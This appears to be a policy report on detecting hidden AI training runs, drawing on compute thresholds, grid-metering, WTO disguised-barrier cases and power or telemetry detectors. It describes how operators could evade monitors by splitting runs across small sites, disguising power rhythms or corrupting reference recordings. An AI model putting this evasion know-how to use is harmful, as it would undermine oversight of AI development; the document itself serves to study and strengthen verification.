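
The last step appears to cost the operator over 120 times as much for about three times the quality-adjusted compute, but that cost is very uncertain. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator to use faster connections and a different penalty for averaging copies, and found that only 298 sites of the same kind were needed for 10²⁶ FLOP. By our calculation, those sites would cost about $240 million at Rahman's price per chip, so a monitor should not count on expense to prevent such a run.

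Nobody has published a distributed run of this size. The largest that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with no more than 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies and to models 10 to 300 times larger. Rahman also assumes that the operator never runs short of fresh training data. The result for 10²⁵ FLOP deserves more confidence than the one for 10²⁶, because 34 sites are not far beyond what researchers have tested.

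Rahman mainly proposes adding a memory limit. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that stays below a limit on computing power can still hold a fairly large model. Rahman would require any site to register if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Most research workstations and single AI servers would remain exempt. By contrast, an American executive order in force from 2023 to early 2025 set its reporting limit for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

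The memory limit would reduce the largest model that an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman expects it to raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly 50%. An extra $15 million would hardly deter a large company, but the operator would also need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and each additional site would increase the chance of being noticed.

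### Searching the electricity grid

A site too small for a satellite to spot still uses a noticeable amount of electricity. Parshall examined sites of 16 to 2,048 chips in the United States. Even the smallest draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 average households, so it would stand out at once on a household meter.

A small training site with its own commercial meter is also easy to find, according to Parshall, because it runs day and night. Its load factor, which is its average power use divided by its peak, is close to 1. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5. In one collection of measured buildings that averaged over 50 kW, only 6 of 796 had a typical load factor above 0.9, as did about 8 of 492,000 in a detailed model of American commercial buildings.

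The test would falsely flag about 3,700 buildings of that size across the country if the first of these two sources is representative, and about eight if the second is right. Inspectors could visit all of them in either case. But a 16-chip site uses only half as much power as the smallest buildings in the comparison, and the false-alarm rate among buildings of its size could be different.

Electricity companies already do this kind of work. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they had some 4,000 sites using 20–40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters and investigated the difference. It cut the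 thefts by more than 80%. BC Hydro was using the two-record method, which works better on electricity than on chips because engineers can measure both quantities continuously and very accurately.

However, BC Hydro was looking for power that nobody paid for. An operator that shares the meter of a factory or office block and pays the bill leaves no unpaid power to find. Parshall considers these sites impossible to detect directly and instead counts the buildings that could contain one, assuming that extra power use above a fifth of the host's normal use would attract attention. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048, and only around 50 industrial sites could hide the 20,000 or so chips needed to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two years.

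Inspectors would then visit a random selection of these buildings:

chance of missing every site = (1 − share of buildings inspected)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of hidden sites. With 131 of them among 235,000 buildings, inspecting 2.3% of the buildings over two years leaves only a 5% chance of missing them all. Parshall's results for a 95% chance of finding at least one site, for an operator with no memory limit, are roughly:

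| Size of run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites, 24,100 inspections a year | 2 sites, 8,200 a year | 1 site, 330 a year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites, 2,600 a year | 18 sites, 1,600 a year | 1 site, 330 a year |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites, 270 a year | 174 sites, 180 a year | 12 sites, 80 a year |

(Parshall assumes a number format that doubles the chips' speed, so these runs need fewer chips than the earlier table implies.)

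The largest runs are the easiest to catch because they need the most sites. If small sites are hidden inside the largest hosts, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 40,000 inspections a year. The American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000, so inspectors with its capacity could miss such a run. The estimates also assume that inspectors never overlook a site in a building they visit. If they overlooked half of the sites, they would need about twice as many visits.

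Unlike the statistical tests for hidden protectionism, random inspections don't cast suspicion on anyone, but almost every visit would disturb an innocent business. With 13 hidden sites among 235,000 buildings, inspectors would visit an average of about 18,000 buildings for each hidden site they found.

Someone involved in such a network may expose it before an inspector does. Rahman expects hundreds of sites to need a large workforce, but by Parshall's figures a 16-chip site needs about one repair visit a year, and one or two technicians could look after 130 of them. Somebody at each host building probably has to know about the arrangement too. If each of 131 hosts has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 48%, compared with 6% for 13 hosts.

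The most important limitation is that Parshall assumes the inspector can trust the electricity data. This is reasonable when a government is searching for a private company in its own territory, but a government running a secret project could alter the data. No foreign country keeps a second record of the electricity used inside China or the United States to check against, whereas Japan had its own export records when France held up Japanese video recorders. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

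### Splitting a run and splitting a payment

Rahman compares distributed training with "structuring", which means splitting a large sum of money into payments small enough to avoid a reporting rule. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a sum to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Rahman argues that investigators who can detect structuring could also detect undisclosed purchases of computing hardware.

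The comparison with banking holds only in part, because a bank can add up one customer's deposits, but nobody adds up chips in different buildings under different names. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to total each customer's chip use and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold. This would help only if the companies shared their totals, and it would not cover chips the operator owns.

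Splitting a run is also far more expensive than splitting a payment. Rahman estimates that distributing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP makes it about three times as expensive, while an extra deposit takes only a few minutes. A training site also has to go unnoticed for months or years, whereas a deposit is over quickly.

The smuggling cases cast doubt on Rahman's view that hardware purchases worth millions to billions of dollars are easy to detect when private organizations in market economies make them. If prosecutors are right about Supermicro, $2.5 billion of hardware was diverted before they brought charges, about 80 times the $31 million in Rahman's example.

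We suggest that lawmakers could still borrow the offence of structuring, by making it illegal to divide chips between sites to stay below a registration limit, whatever the chips were doing. MIRI's draft moves in this direction by treating chips with a fast enough connection as a single cluster, but Parshall points out that nobody can enforce this when the chips are sold. An offence based on intent would not help inspectors find the first site, but once they had found it, prosecutors could act without first proving how large the whole run was.

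### Will the thresholds last?

Sceptics argue that none of this will matter for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

The rate of improvement within that range determines how soon a single unregistered site could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models. By the earlier arithmetic, 16 H100s running for two years perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/240 of that amount. Ignoring the site's limited memory, it will catch up in about five years if methods improve threefold each year, or in about 16 months if they improve sixtyfold. Barnett thinks monitoring based on computation would probably become infeasible if improvement continued unchecked, for instance once a single consumer chip could train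 a dangerous model.

Thresholds can also become too low. Ansari notes that the largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator has to keep raising the threshold to monitor only the leading developers, but has to keep lowering it if the concern is a fixed level of danger.

A monitor who discovers a training run only after it has finished may be too late to stop the model from being used. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and other governments may have no way to check that its owner has deleted every copy.

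An alternative to searching for sites is to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this because only a few companies make advanced chips, while secret data centres may be hard to detect and distributed training lets many small ones work together. A chip's location could also be checked remotely. A server at a known location would send the chip a coded request, and the delay before the reply would show the maximum distance between them, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Rahman rates a register of chips with this feature as highly effective against private operators and moderately effective against governments. But existing chips do not have it, and owners could not add it to many of them.

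Growth in the total stock of chips would reduce the problem of older chips but not remove it. If every new chip were registered from now on and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, unregistered chips would fall to about 15% of the total in two years. Tens of millions of them would still exist, minus any that owners had scrapped.

Barnett's other responses are to lower the limits as methods improve, which means monitoring more and more ordinary computer owners, or to restrict the research that improves the methods. Rahman assumes that a strict agreement would slow improvement to 50% a year. A 16-chip site would then need over 13 years, rather than five, to match a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. But Scher found that many important research experiments are too small to detect reliably, so the research restrictions would be harder to enforce than the limits they protect.

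How much a hidden 16-chip site matters depends on what the law requires. If developers only have to declare large training runs, better methods help lawful developers too, and the hidden site's models stay far behind their newest ones. If the law bans runs above a limit, lawful developers have to stop there, so a hidden site that keeps improving could eventually overtake them.

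## How do trade tribunals tell a disguised barrier from an honest rule?

A monitor may not know what the chips at a computing site are for, even if it has found the site or the owner has declared it. Trade judges face a similar problem. They can read a government's rule, but they must decide whether it serves its stated purpose.

Article XX of the GATT lets a government depart from the usual trade rules to protect health or conserve natural resources, among other aims. Its opening paragraph forbids using such a measure for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a "disguised restriction on international trade". The same phrase appears in Article 5.5 of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. A government breaches that article if it demands different levels of safety in comparable situations, the difference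 is arbitrary or unjustifiable, and the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction.

Governments rarely admit to protectionism, so judges look for outward signs of it. *Determining a Measure's Purpose* (2016) cites a ruling on Chile's alcohol tax, which was 27% on drinks of up to 35% alcohol and higher on stronger ones. To decide whether the tax protected Chilean producers, the judges examined "the design, the architecture and the structure" of the tax itself.

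A WTO case begins before a panel, usually of three people. In the 1990s, when the cases below arose, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body.

### Gasoline: a published rule can be a disguise

In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to stop gasoline from becoming dirtier than it had been in 1990. American refiners generally had to match the quality of their own 1990 gasoline, while importers had to match a fixed national standard. Venezuela and Brazil complained about this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard was 100 on a pollution scale. An American refiner whose gasoline had scored 120 in 1990 could keep selling it, but an importer of identical gasoline had to bring it down to 100.

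The Appellate Body ruled on *US–Gasoline* in April 1996. According to the WTO's report of the ruling, the judges accepted that the rule was related to conserving clean air. They then required the United States to prove that it was applying the rule fairly, because a government that claims an exception must show that it isn't abusing that exception.

The United States argued mainly that the EPA would have had trouble checking records at foreign refineries, and that importers would have been tempted to attribute each cargo to the refinery with the most lenient baseline. The judges agreed that these difficulties were real "to some degree". But American anti-dumping officials already used foreign companies' data, and turned to other information only when a company supplied no data or they could not verify what it supplied. The United States had not shown that it had tried to arrange similar checks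 with Venezuela and Brazil. It had also considered what the fixed standard would cost American refiners, but apparently not what it would cost foreign ones.

The judges concluded from these two omissions that the United States must have foreseen the discrimination. They held that the rule was both unjustifiable discrimination and a disguised restriction, even though the EPA had published it. In their view, the term "disguised restriction" covers not only concealed or unannounced restrictions but also unjustifiable discrimination under cover of a measure that formally fits one of the exceptions.

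The judges also declined to make the conservation exception depend on a rule's measured effects, because causes are hard to prove and a conservation measure may take years to work. A tribunal can therefore rule without the statistical evidence economists use to look for hidden protection.

Some critics thought the ruling was too lenient. Raghavan (1996) argued that the judges had probably given powerful industrial countries more scope to restrict trade by relaxing the test for conservation measures.

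### Salmon: three warning signals

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon in 1975 to keep out fish diseases. When Canada asked to export fresh and frozen salmon there, Australian officials studied the risk from wild Pacific salmon caught at sea. Their draft report of May 1995 recommended admitting headless, gutted fish under certain conditions, but the final report of December 1996 recommended keeping the ban.

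Meanwhile, Australia admitted whole frozen herring for use as bait without any specific health controls. It also imported nearly 59 million live ornamental fish between 1988 and 1995, subject to inspection and, for freshwater species, at least two weeks of quarantine. Canada argued that these imports were at least as dangerous as its salmon.

The judges applied Article 5.5 in three steps. They first asked whether the situations were comparable. Australia argued that the risks had to match closely, but the WTO's appeal report, *Australia* (1998), held that one shared disease of concern was enough. Australia clearly demanded more safety from salmon, which it banned, than from the other fish.

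The second step was to decide whether that difference was arbitrary or unjustifiable. A higher risk from salmon could have justified it, but the evidence before the WTO panel suggested that the risk was lower. Anglers put bait straight into the water, while people buy salmon to eat. One of the panel's scientific advisers ranked live ornamental fish as the most dangerous, bait second and ocean-caught salmon last, and Australia accepted the ranking as a generalization. Of the 24 diseases that worried Australia, scientists had found only five in this type of salmon.

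Australia objected that nobody could compare the risks without fully assessing each product. The panel replied that it did not need scientific certainty. Canada had produced enough evidence that Australia had to respond, and Australia had offered no evidence that salmon was riskier.

The third step was to decide whether the difference resulted in a disguised restriction. The panel relied on three "warning signals" and three additional factors, and the Appellate Body reviewed each of them:

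| Sign | Evidence | Weight on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signal: arbitrary difference | Bait and ornamental fish were at least as risky as salmon | A warning, but not proof |
| Warning signal: size of the difference | A ban on salmon, but entry for the others | A separate warning, because the difference was so large |
| Warning signal: no proper risk assessment | The final report did not meet the agreement's requirements | A "strong indication" of disguise, but not enough alone |
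| Additional factor: discrimination between products | Australia treated salmon worse than the other fish | None, because it repeated the first signal |
| Additional factor: unexplained reversal | The draft would have admitted salmon, but the final report kept the ban | Relevant together with other signs, but not enough alone |
| Additional factor: weak controls at home | Australia did not restrict the movement of salmon within the country | Little |

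The missing risk assessment mattered most because a government that bans a product to prevent disease should be able to show how likely the disease is to arrive. The final report discussed many possible dangers but did not properly evaluate how likely they were.

The reversal between the two reports was the closest thing to evidence of motive. The panel repeatedly asked Australia to explain it, and Australia cited new scientific information and a reappraisal of the old. But the panel's experts all said that no relevant new evidence had appeared between the reports. Canada claimed that Tasmanian salmon producers had hired a lobbying firm to get the draft reversed, and Australia answered that lobbying was a normal part of democracy. The panel concluded that the decisive reason for the change "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect the salmon industry.

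The last factor was weaker. A fish disease called EHN was present in the state of Victoria but not in Tasmania, yet Australia let fish products move freely between them. Australia said EHN was not a serious disease of salmon, and the Appellate Body gave the panel's doubts little weight.

The Appellate Body considered the five remaining signs together and upheld the finding of a disguised restriction. Earlier that year, it had been stricter about the evidence in *EC–Hormones*, a dispute over the European Union's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. The EU was much more tolerant of two growth-promoting drugs used in pig feed, and the Appellate Body found that difference arbitrary. But it overturned a panel's finding of a disguised restriction because neither the structure of the rules nor the other evidence supported it.

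### Film: suspicion without a proven link

*Japan–Film* shows how much harder a case becomes when the alleged barrier is mostly informal. The American company Kodak was struggling to sell photographic film in Japan, the home market of its rival Fuji. The US government opened an investigation in July 1995 (Federal Register, 1996) and later took the dispute to the WTO.

The United States alleged that Japan had spent more than 30 years keeping foreign film out of the usual distribution channels, limiting the large shops that might have sold it, and restricting sales promotions. Its list of 16 measures included laws, a survey of trading terms and a manual for film distributors. The United States also cited "administrative guidance", informal government advice that companies may feel obliged to follow.

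The United States' main legal claim, unlike the one about salmon, was that the measures had deprived it of the benefit of Japan's tariff cuts, even if they broke no trade rule. The WTO panel therefore did not have to decide whether the measures were "disguised restrictions" under Article XX, but it still had to decide how much evidence it needed to find that a government had quietly protected an industry.

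In some respects the panel made this easier for the United States. It accepted that non-binding guidance could count as a government measure, and that a rule could harm imports even if its text treated all products alike. The United States had to show only that a measure had made more than a trivial contribution to the harm, not that Japan intended to exclude foreign film.

But because it was challenging measures that might be lawful, the United States had to give a "detailed justification" of its claim. For each measure, it had to show three things:

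- The Japanese government was still applying the measure.
- The United States could not reasonably have expected it when negotiating the tariff cuts.
- The measure had worsened the competitive position of imported film.

The United States submitted a great deal of evidence about how Japanese companies distributed film. The panel replied that the United States had to show that government measures had helped to create or maintain this system. Private companies might have excluded Kodak for their own commercial reasons, and WTO rules bind only governments. The United States failed to prove that link and lost the case in 1998.

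The panel did not accept the informality of the measures as an excuse for the lack of proof. It said a government could not simply assert that measures had been too opaque for it to assess their effects at the time. This protects governments from vague accusations, but it also helps a government that puts as little as possible in writing.

After losing the case, the United States could still make use of Japan's defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Kodak-Fuji Film Case at the WTO* describes a strategy of holding Japan to its statement to the panel that its film market was open.

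### Who has to prove what

In WTO disputes, the side that makes a claim generally has to prove it. Once that side has produced enough evidence to raise a presumption that the claim is true, the other side has to rebut it.

The burden of proof worked differently in the three cases. The United States had to justify its gasoline rule because it was claiming an exception. Canada had to make the initial case against Australia's salmon ban, but could do so largely from Australia's own reports. Australia's failure to explain itself then counted against it. In the film case, the United States was the accuser, so gaps in the evidence counted against it when the available documents did not establish the connection it had to prove.

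### Do the tests catch the right governments?

Honest officials can easily produce inconsistent rules, because they often deal with hazards one at a time and may never compare the rules for salmon with those for goldfish. Australia said it was still reviewing its treatment of other fish.

A law can also look inconsistent because it has more than one aim. Regan (2015), in *Measures with Multiple Purposes*, discusses the EU's ban on seal products, which had an exception for Inuit hunts. The exception did little for seal welfare but helped preserve a traditional way of life. Regan asks whether one aim can justify an exception to a ban that serves another.

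Tribunals do not condemn a rule for inconsistency alone. The EU's hormone ban passed the test for disguised barriers despite an arbitrary difference, although the EU lost on the separate ground that it had no adequate risk assessment. Strict health rules can also survive a WTO challenge completely. The Third World Network reports that Honduras and the Dominican Republic failed on appeal to show that Australia's plain packaging for tobacco broke WTO law. That case was decided under other provisions, so it does not show that the Article 5.5 test is always fair. But an honest government can usually protect itself by recording its reasons and answering questions about them.

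The opposite objection is that tribunals will miss well-disguised protectionism. A government could commission a competent risk assessment, write a neutral rule and keep its early drafts private. The panel could ask about Australia's change of mind only because the 1995 draft was public.

A consistency test can make a trade barrier harder to disguise, because the government may have to apply the same rule to its own industries. To make the salmon ban look consistent, Australia could have banned imported bait too, but an official report described its commercial bait users as extremely dependent on imports. The United States could have held its own refiners to the fixed gasoline standard, but it told the panel that doing so in 1995 would have been physically and financially impossible. The test is much weaker when a government can apply a strict rule to everyone without hurting its own producers.

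A third objection is that judges avoid the real question of what the government intended. *National Treatment in the WTO* (Beckford, 2020) describes an "extreme view" that judges have stopped considering the purpose of regulations under one of the GATT's main rules against discrimination. The panels in the salmon and film cases, which involved other rules, did not ignore intent entirely. The salmon panel openly suspected lobbying, and the film panel said that evidence of intent to restrict imports might make it more willing to find that a measure had restricted them.

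*The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes that tribunals consider motive directly. A measure would pass if its primary objective was a permitted one, even if protectionists had supported it. The paper argues that exceptions give protectionist industries a reason to support policies that benefit the public, and that the existing tests interfere too much with this bargaining.

A rule's primary objective is hard to determine. In the salmon case, judges would have had to weigh the motives of scientists, officials and politicians, with little evidence about any of them. Judges can at least check outward signs, though these are an imperfect guide to motive.

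### Warning signals for a declared computing project

We found no source that applies these tests to AI, but three of the signs seem useful for deciding which declared projects to examine more closely.

Inconsistency between similar cases is one sign that a rule is a disguised barrier. For AI, suppose an operator declares that two data centres with the same chips are both for inference, and shows inspectors the job records at one but refuses at the other. The refusal would be suspicious if the sites served similar customers, but less so if the second handled medical records.

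The second sign is a missing justification. An operator might report a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, but be unable to produce the chip numbers and running times behind that figure. The third sign is an unexplained change of position, such as when an operator's planning application describes a training centre but the operator later declares that the finished site does only inference. Companies change their plans for many innocent reasons, so the monitor should ask for documents from the time of the decision.

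As in the salmon case, the signs are more useful together, provided that the monitor does not count the same fact twice. If they are independent, their effects multiply:

odds after the signs = odds before × strength of sign 1 × strength of sign 2 × strength of sign 3

The strength of a sign is how many times more common it is among violators than among honest operators. Suppose 1% of operators violate the rules and each sign has a strength of three. One sign raises the probability of a violation to about 3%, and three raise it to about 21%. If two of the three describe the same fact, the correct figure is about 8%. The Appellate Body avoided the mistake of counting one fact twice when it removed the repeated factor.

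A monitor could also borrow the anti-dumping practice that came up in the gasoline case, accepting an operator's own figures if it could verify them and otherwise using a default estimate. The default might assume that every chip had been training throughout the period. For 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, the estimate would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. This would give operators a strong reason to keep good records. The default would determine only who had to provide evidence, not whether a training run had taken place.

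The comparison with trade law becomes weaker here. In the salmon case, Australia's policies of banning salmon and admitting herring were public, so the judges mainly had to decide what those facts meant. An AI monitor starts with a declaration that may be false, and must first find out what the chips were doing. Its position is closer to that of the United States in the film case, where the two sides disputed whether old policies were still in force and whether the government or private companies had shaped the market. The United States had plenty of grounds for suspicion but lost because it could not establish what the government had done.

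## Can a meter tell training from permitted work in a declared data centre?

An operator that declares a data centre as an inference site can still train a model inside it. This is the closest counterpart in AI to a disguised trade barrier, because outsiders know the site exists and only its stated purpose is false. Trade judges have only indirect signs of a rule's purpose, but someone monitoring chips may have better evidence, since training and inference use electricity differently.

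### Why training has a rhythm

To train a model, chips process a batch of data, calculate how each parameter should change, and then change it. Calculating the changes takes about twice as much computation as processing the data, so training on a page of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it. This difference alone doesn't reveal training, because an operator can process fewer pages.

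A snapshot of a chip's activity doesn't always show whether it is training a model either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many calculations the chip did for each piece of data it fetched from memory. For about 35% of these kinds of work, the result fell within the range typical of training.

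The pattern of power use over time is more distinctive. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step. Each chip computes its share at high power, then they all exchange results before the next step begins, and their power use drops by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronised, the whole building's power use rises and falls roughly once a second.

Unlike in training, the chips' busy and quiet periods mostly do not line up during inference, because users' requests arrive at random and differ in length.

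### Following the rhythm from outside

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter on the building's power supply. The monitor owns the meter, so it does not have to trust the operator's figures. Like Japan's export statistics in the Poitiers case, the readings are a record that the suspect does not keep.

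The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested connection can slow a run for seconds to hours. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency then loses the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their tracker takes five minutes of readings, cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each frame. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

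score = average over frames of [log(strength of chosen frequency ÷ typical strength) − steps moved since the last frame]

A path gains one point whenever its frequency is about 2.7 times as strong as the typical one, and loses one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency. A drifting rhythm still scores well, because the path can follow it with few steps. Random noise also contains strong frequencies, but they jump around so much that the penalties cancel most of the gains. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

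Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated data centres that used most of their power for either one large training run or inference. They set the threshold so that 1% of the inference recordings would trigger it. The tracker detected between 96% and 100% of training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% with no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

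A simple meter will do, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the readings were too far apart to show a one-second cycle. A meter that only totals electricity use every quarter of an hour would show no cycle at all.

None of these figures comes from a real data centre. The simulated training runs are based on published measurements, but companies keep recordings from whole facilities private, so outsiders could not check the simulation against them. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The false-alarm rate is therefore less certain than the detection rate, because it depends entirely on what ordinary inference looks like at the meter.

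### Three false alarms a day

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, not to a day or to a site. A day contains 288 such windows:

expected false alarms per day = 288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

If the windows are independent, an innocent site has about a 94% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day, and a monitor watching 1,000 innocent sites would receive about 2,880 false alarms a day. If one inference site in 100 is secretly training, a single alarm from a randomly chosen site and window would raise the probability that the site is training from 1% to only about 49%.

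But a large training run lasts for weeks, so the monitor can wait for more evidence. A site that trains without hiding it would trigger at least 276 of the day's 288 windows, compared with about three at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues pool the windows by keeping a running total for each site. The total starts at 1, and each new window multiplies it:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

Here *p* is roughly the share of the 5,000 innocent windows that score at least as high as the new window. A window in the middle of the innocent range multiplies the total by about 0.7, and one in the top 1% multiplies it by 5. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two in a row take the total past 1,000, which triggers the alarm. By this arithmetic, the test could detect a blatant training run in ten minutes.

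At an innocent site the multipliers average 1, so the total has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the monitor watches. In the simulations, three of 2,000 innocent sites raised an alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit. A monitor of 1,000 innocent sites would expect about one false alarm in total, whereas the window-by-window rule would produce thousands a day.

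### What hiding costs

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew exactly how the tracker worked and tried to avoid it. They tested eight strategies at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 of them, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute windows.

The two most successful attempts hid 55% and 73% of windows. Neither slowed the chips down, but both made the training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a very small language model, with 30 million parameters, on a single chip. The attempt that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computation to produce an equally good model, and the one that hid 73% needed 93% more.

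Pooling the evidence also caught most of these runs. It flagged every run of the first kind within six hours. It flagged 44% of the second kind within an hour and 87% within a day, but the test would have missed nearly all of the remaining 13% however long it ran.

If the slowdown measured at small scale held for a large run, a job that takes 29,000 H100s 100 days would take 193 days and have roughly a one in eight chance of staying hidden. A company in a close race would probably not accept that, but a government with a spare data centre might.

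A determined operator would probably do somewhat better than these figures suggest. When Kimpson and colleagues gave the evader better training settings, the extra computation fell from 93% to 81%. The 87% detection rate is also an average over runs with randomly chosen characteristics, which a real evader would choose deliberately. Nobody knows whether the penalty is larger or smaller for a model thousands of times the size of the one in the experiment.

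### Innocent work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm, which activities other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a regular cycle, including an ordinary scientific program and inference requests arriving at even intervals. They also tried three detectors that were more elaborate than the tracker and combined several features of the power signal. Each one labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

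Some permitted work in real data centres may look like this, such as running a model over a large backlog of documents in regular batches. Pooling the evidence removes accidental alarms, but it would not help an operator doing such work, because the rhythm of the batches appears in window after window and the running total climbs just as it would for a training run. The one in 1,000 limit holds only for sites whose work resembles the inference in the simulation.

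Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a monitor could keep a list of the known innocent rhythms at each facility. Compiling the list would require access to the building, and a long list would give a dishonest operator more excuses. A pooled alarm is therefore a good reason to ask for the site's job records, just as an unexplained reversal was a good reason to question Australia about salmon, but it does not prove that anyone trained a model.

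The meter also cannot show how large a training run is. That hardly matters if the operator has declared only inference, because any large run contradicts the declaration. But if the operator may carry out small training runs, the meter will pick those up too, and the monitor cannot tell from its readings whether one has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. To protect the electricity grid, operators may also install equipment that smooths a data centre's power use, and the monitor would then need a meter on the chips' side of that equipment.

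### Sensors closer to the chips

A sensor beside the chip gets a much clearer signal than a meter on the building. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer version of the H100, and took millions of readings a second. According to Kimpson and colleagues, this method distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Four attempts at evasion reduced the chip's output by 28% to 69%.

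The detector in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) learns only from recordings of permitted work and flags anything else, so its designers don't need to know in advance what cheating looks like. In 23.4 hours of real measurements, it flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those from five attempts at disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically after three seconds.

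The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate were typical and each of 10,000 chips had its own sensor, the monitor would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor would therefore have to combine signals across chips as well as across windows.

The more serious weakness is the reference recording. If it leaves out a permitted activity, the error is obvious because the alarm goes off almost constantly. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal and can miss later training without raising a suspicious number of alarms. Trade economists also depend on a clean record of normal behaviour, but an importer in 1998 could not falsify Hong Kong's records. Here an inspector would have to control what the chips do during the recording.

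Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. They collected these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and nearly half of those were disguised. Their classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, one chip working around the clock without training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day.

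The researchers then ran five rounds in which an evader looked for weaknesses and the classifier learned from the result. The classifier was right 95% of the time on average when tested on a new disguise. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% for evaders who had studied the classifier's inner workings. Disguised runs that used several chips were easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between chips revealed them. All the experiments ran on single machines with at most eight chips.

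The suspect may control the equipment that produces these readings, and could then send false figures. The risk is small when a cloud company monitors a customer, who controls neither the chips nor the software that runs the machine. For owners who control both, Rahman and Tajdari assume three protections: chips whose readings the owner cannot alter, a signed channel that carries the readings to the monitor, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Until these protections are in place, the method suits cloud companies better than it suits an inspector checking a government.

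| Study | Source of the readings | Tested on | Training detected | Permitted work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the building's supply | Simulated data centres | 96–100% of five-minute windows | 1% of windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cables | One real chip | 97% accuracy overall | Included in the 97% |
| Kimpson | Coil measuring the chip's current | 23.4 hours of real measurements | At least 99.9% of windows | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
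| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own reports | Real machines with up to eight chips | 98.9% of 30-second windows | 3.06% of windows |

The detection rate in the first row covers only operators who were not hiding, while those in the last two rows include disguised training.

### Checking samples of declared work

None of these sensors reads the model or the data, which makes them easier for an operator to accept but limits what a monitor can learn from them. With the operator's help, the monitor can check the work itself.

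One method is recomputation, in which the operator keeps a record of its models' inputs and outputs. The monitor picks some entries at random, runs the inputs through the same model on a separate machine, and compares the results with the record. If they match, the declared model could have produced the declared output.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work between parties that distrust each other. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of the traffic between machines. The operator stores the full records but commits to their contents in advance, so it cannot rewrite them later. When the monitor challenges an entry, the operator feeds it into a sealed computer that reports only what both sides have agreed it may reveal.

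Random sampling is efficient for this purpose. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one:

chance of missing every false entry = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

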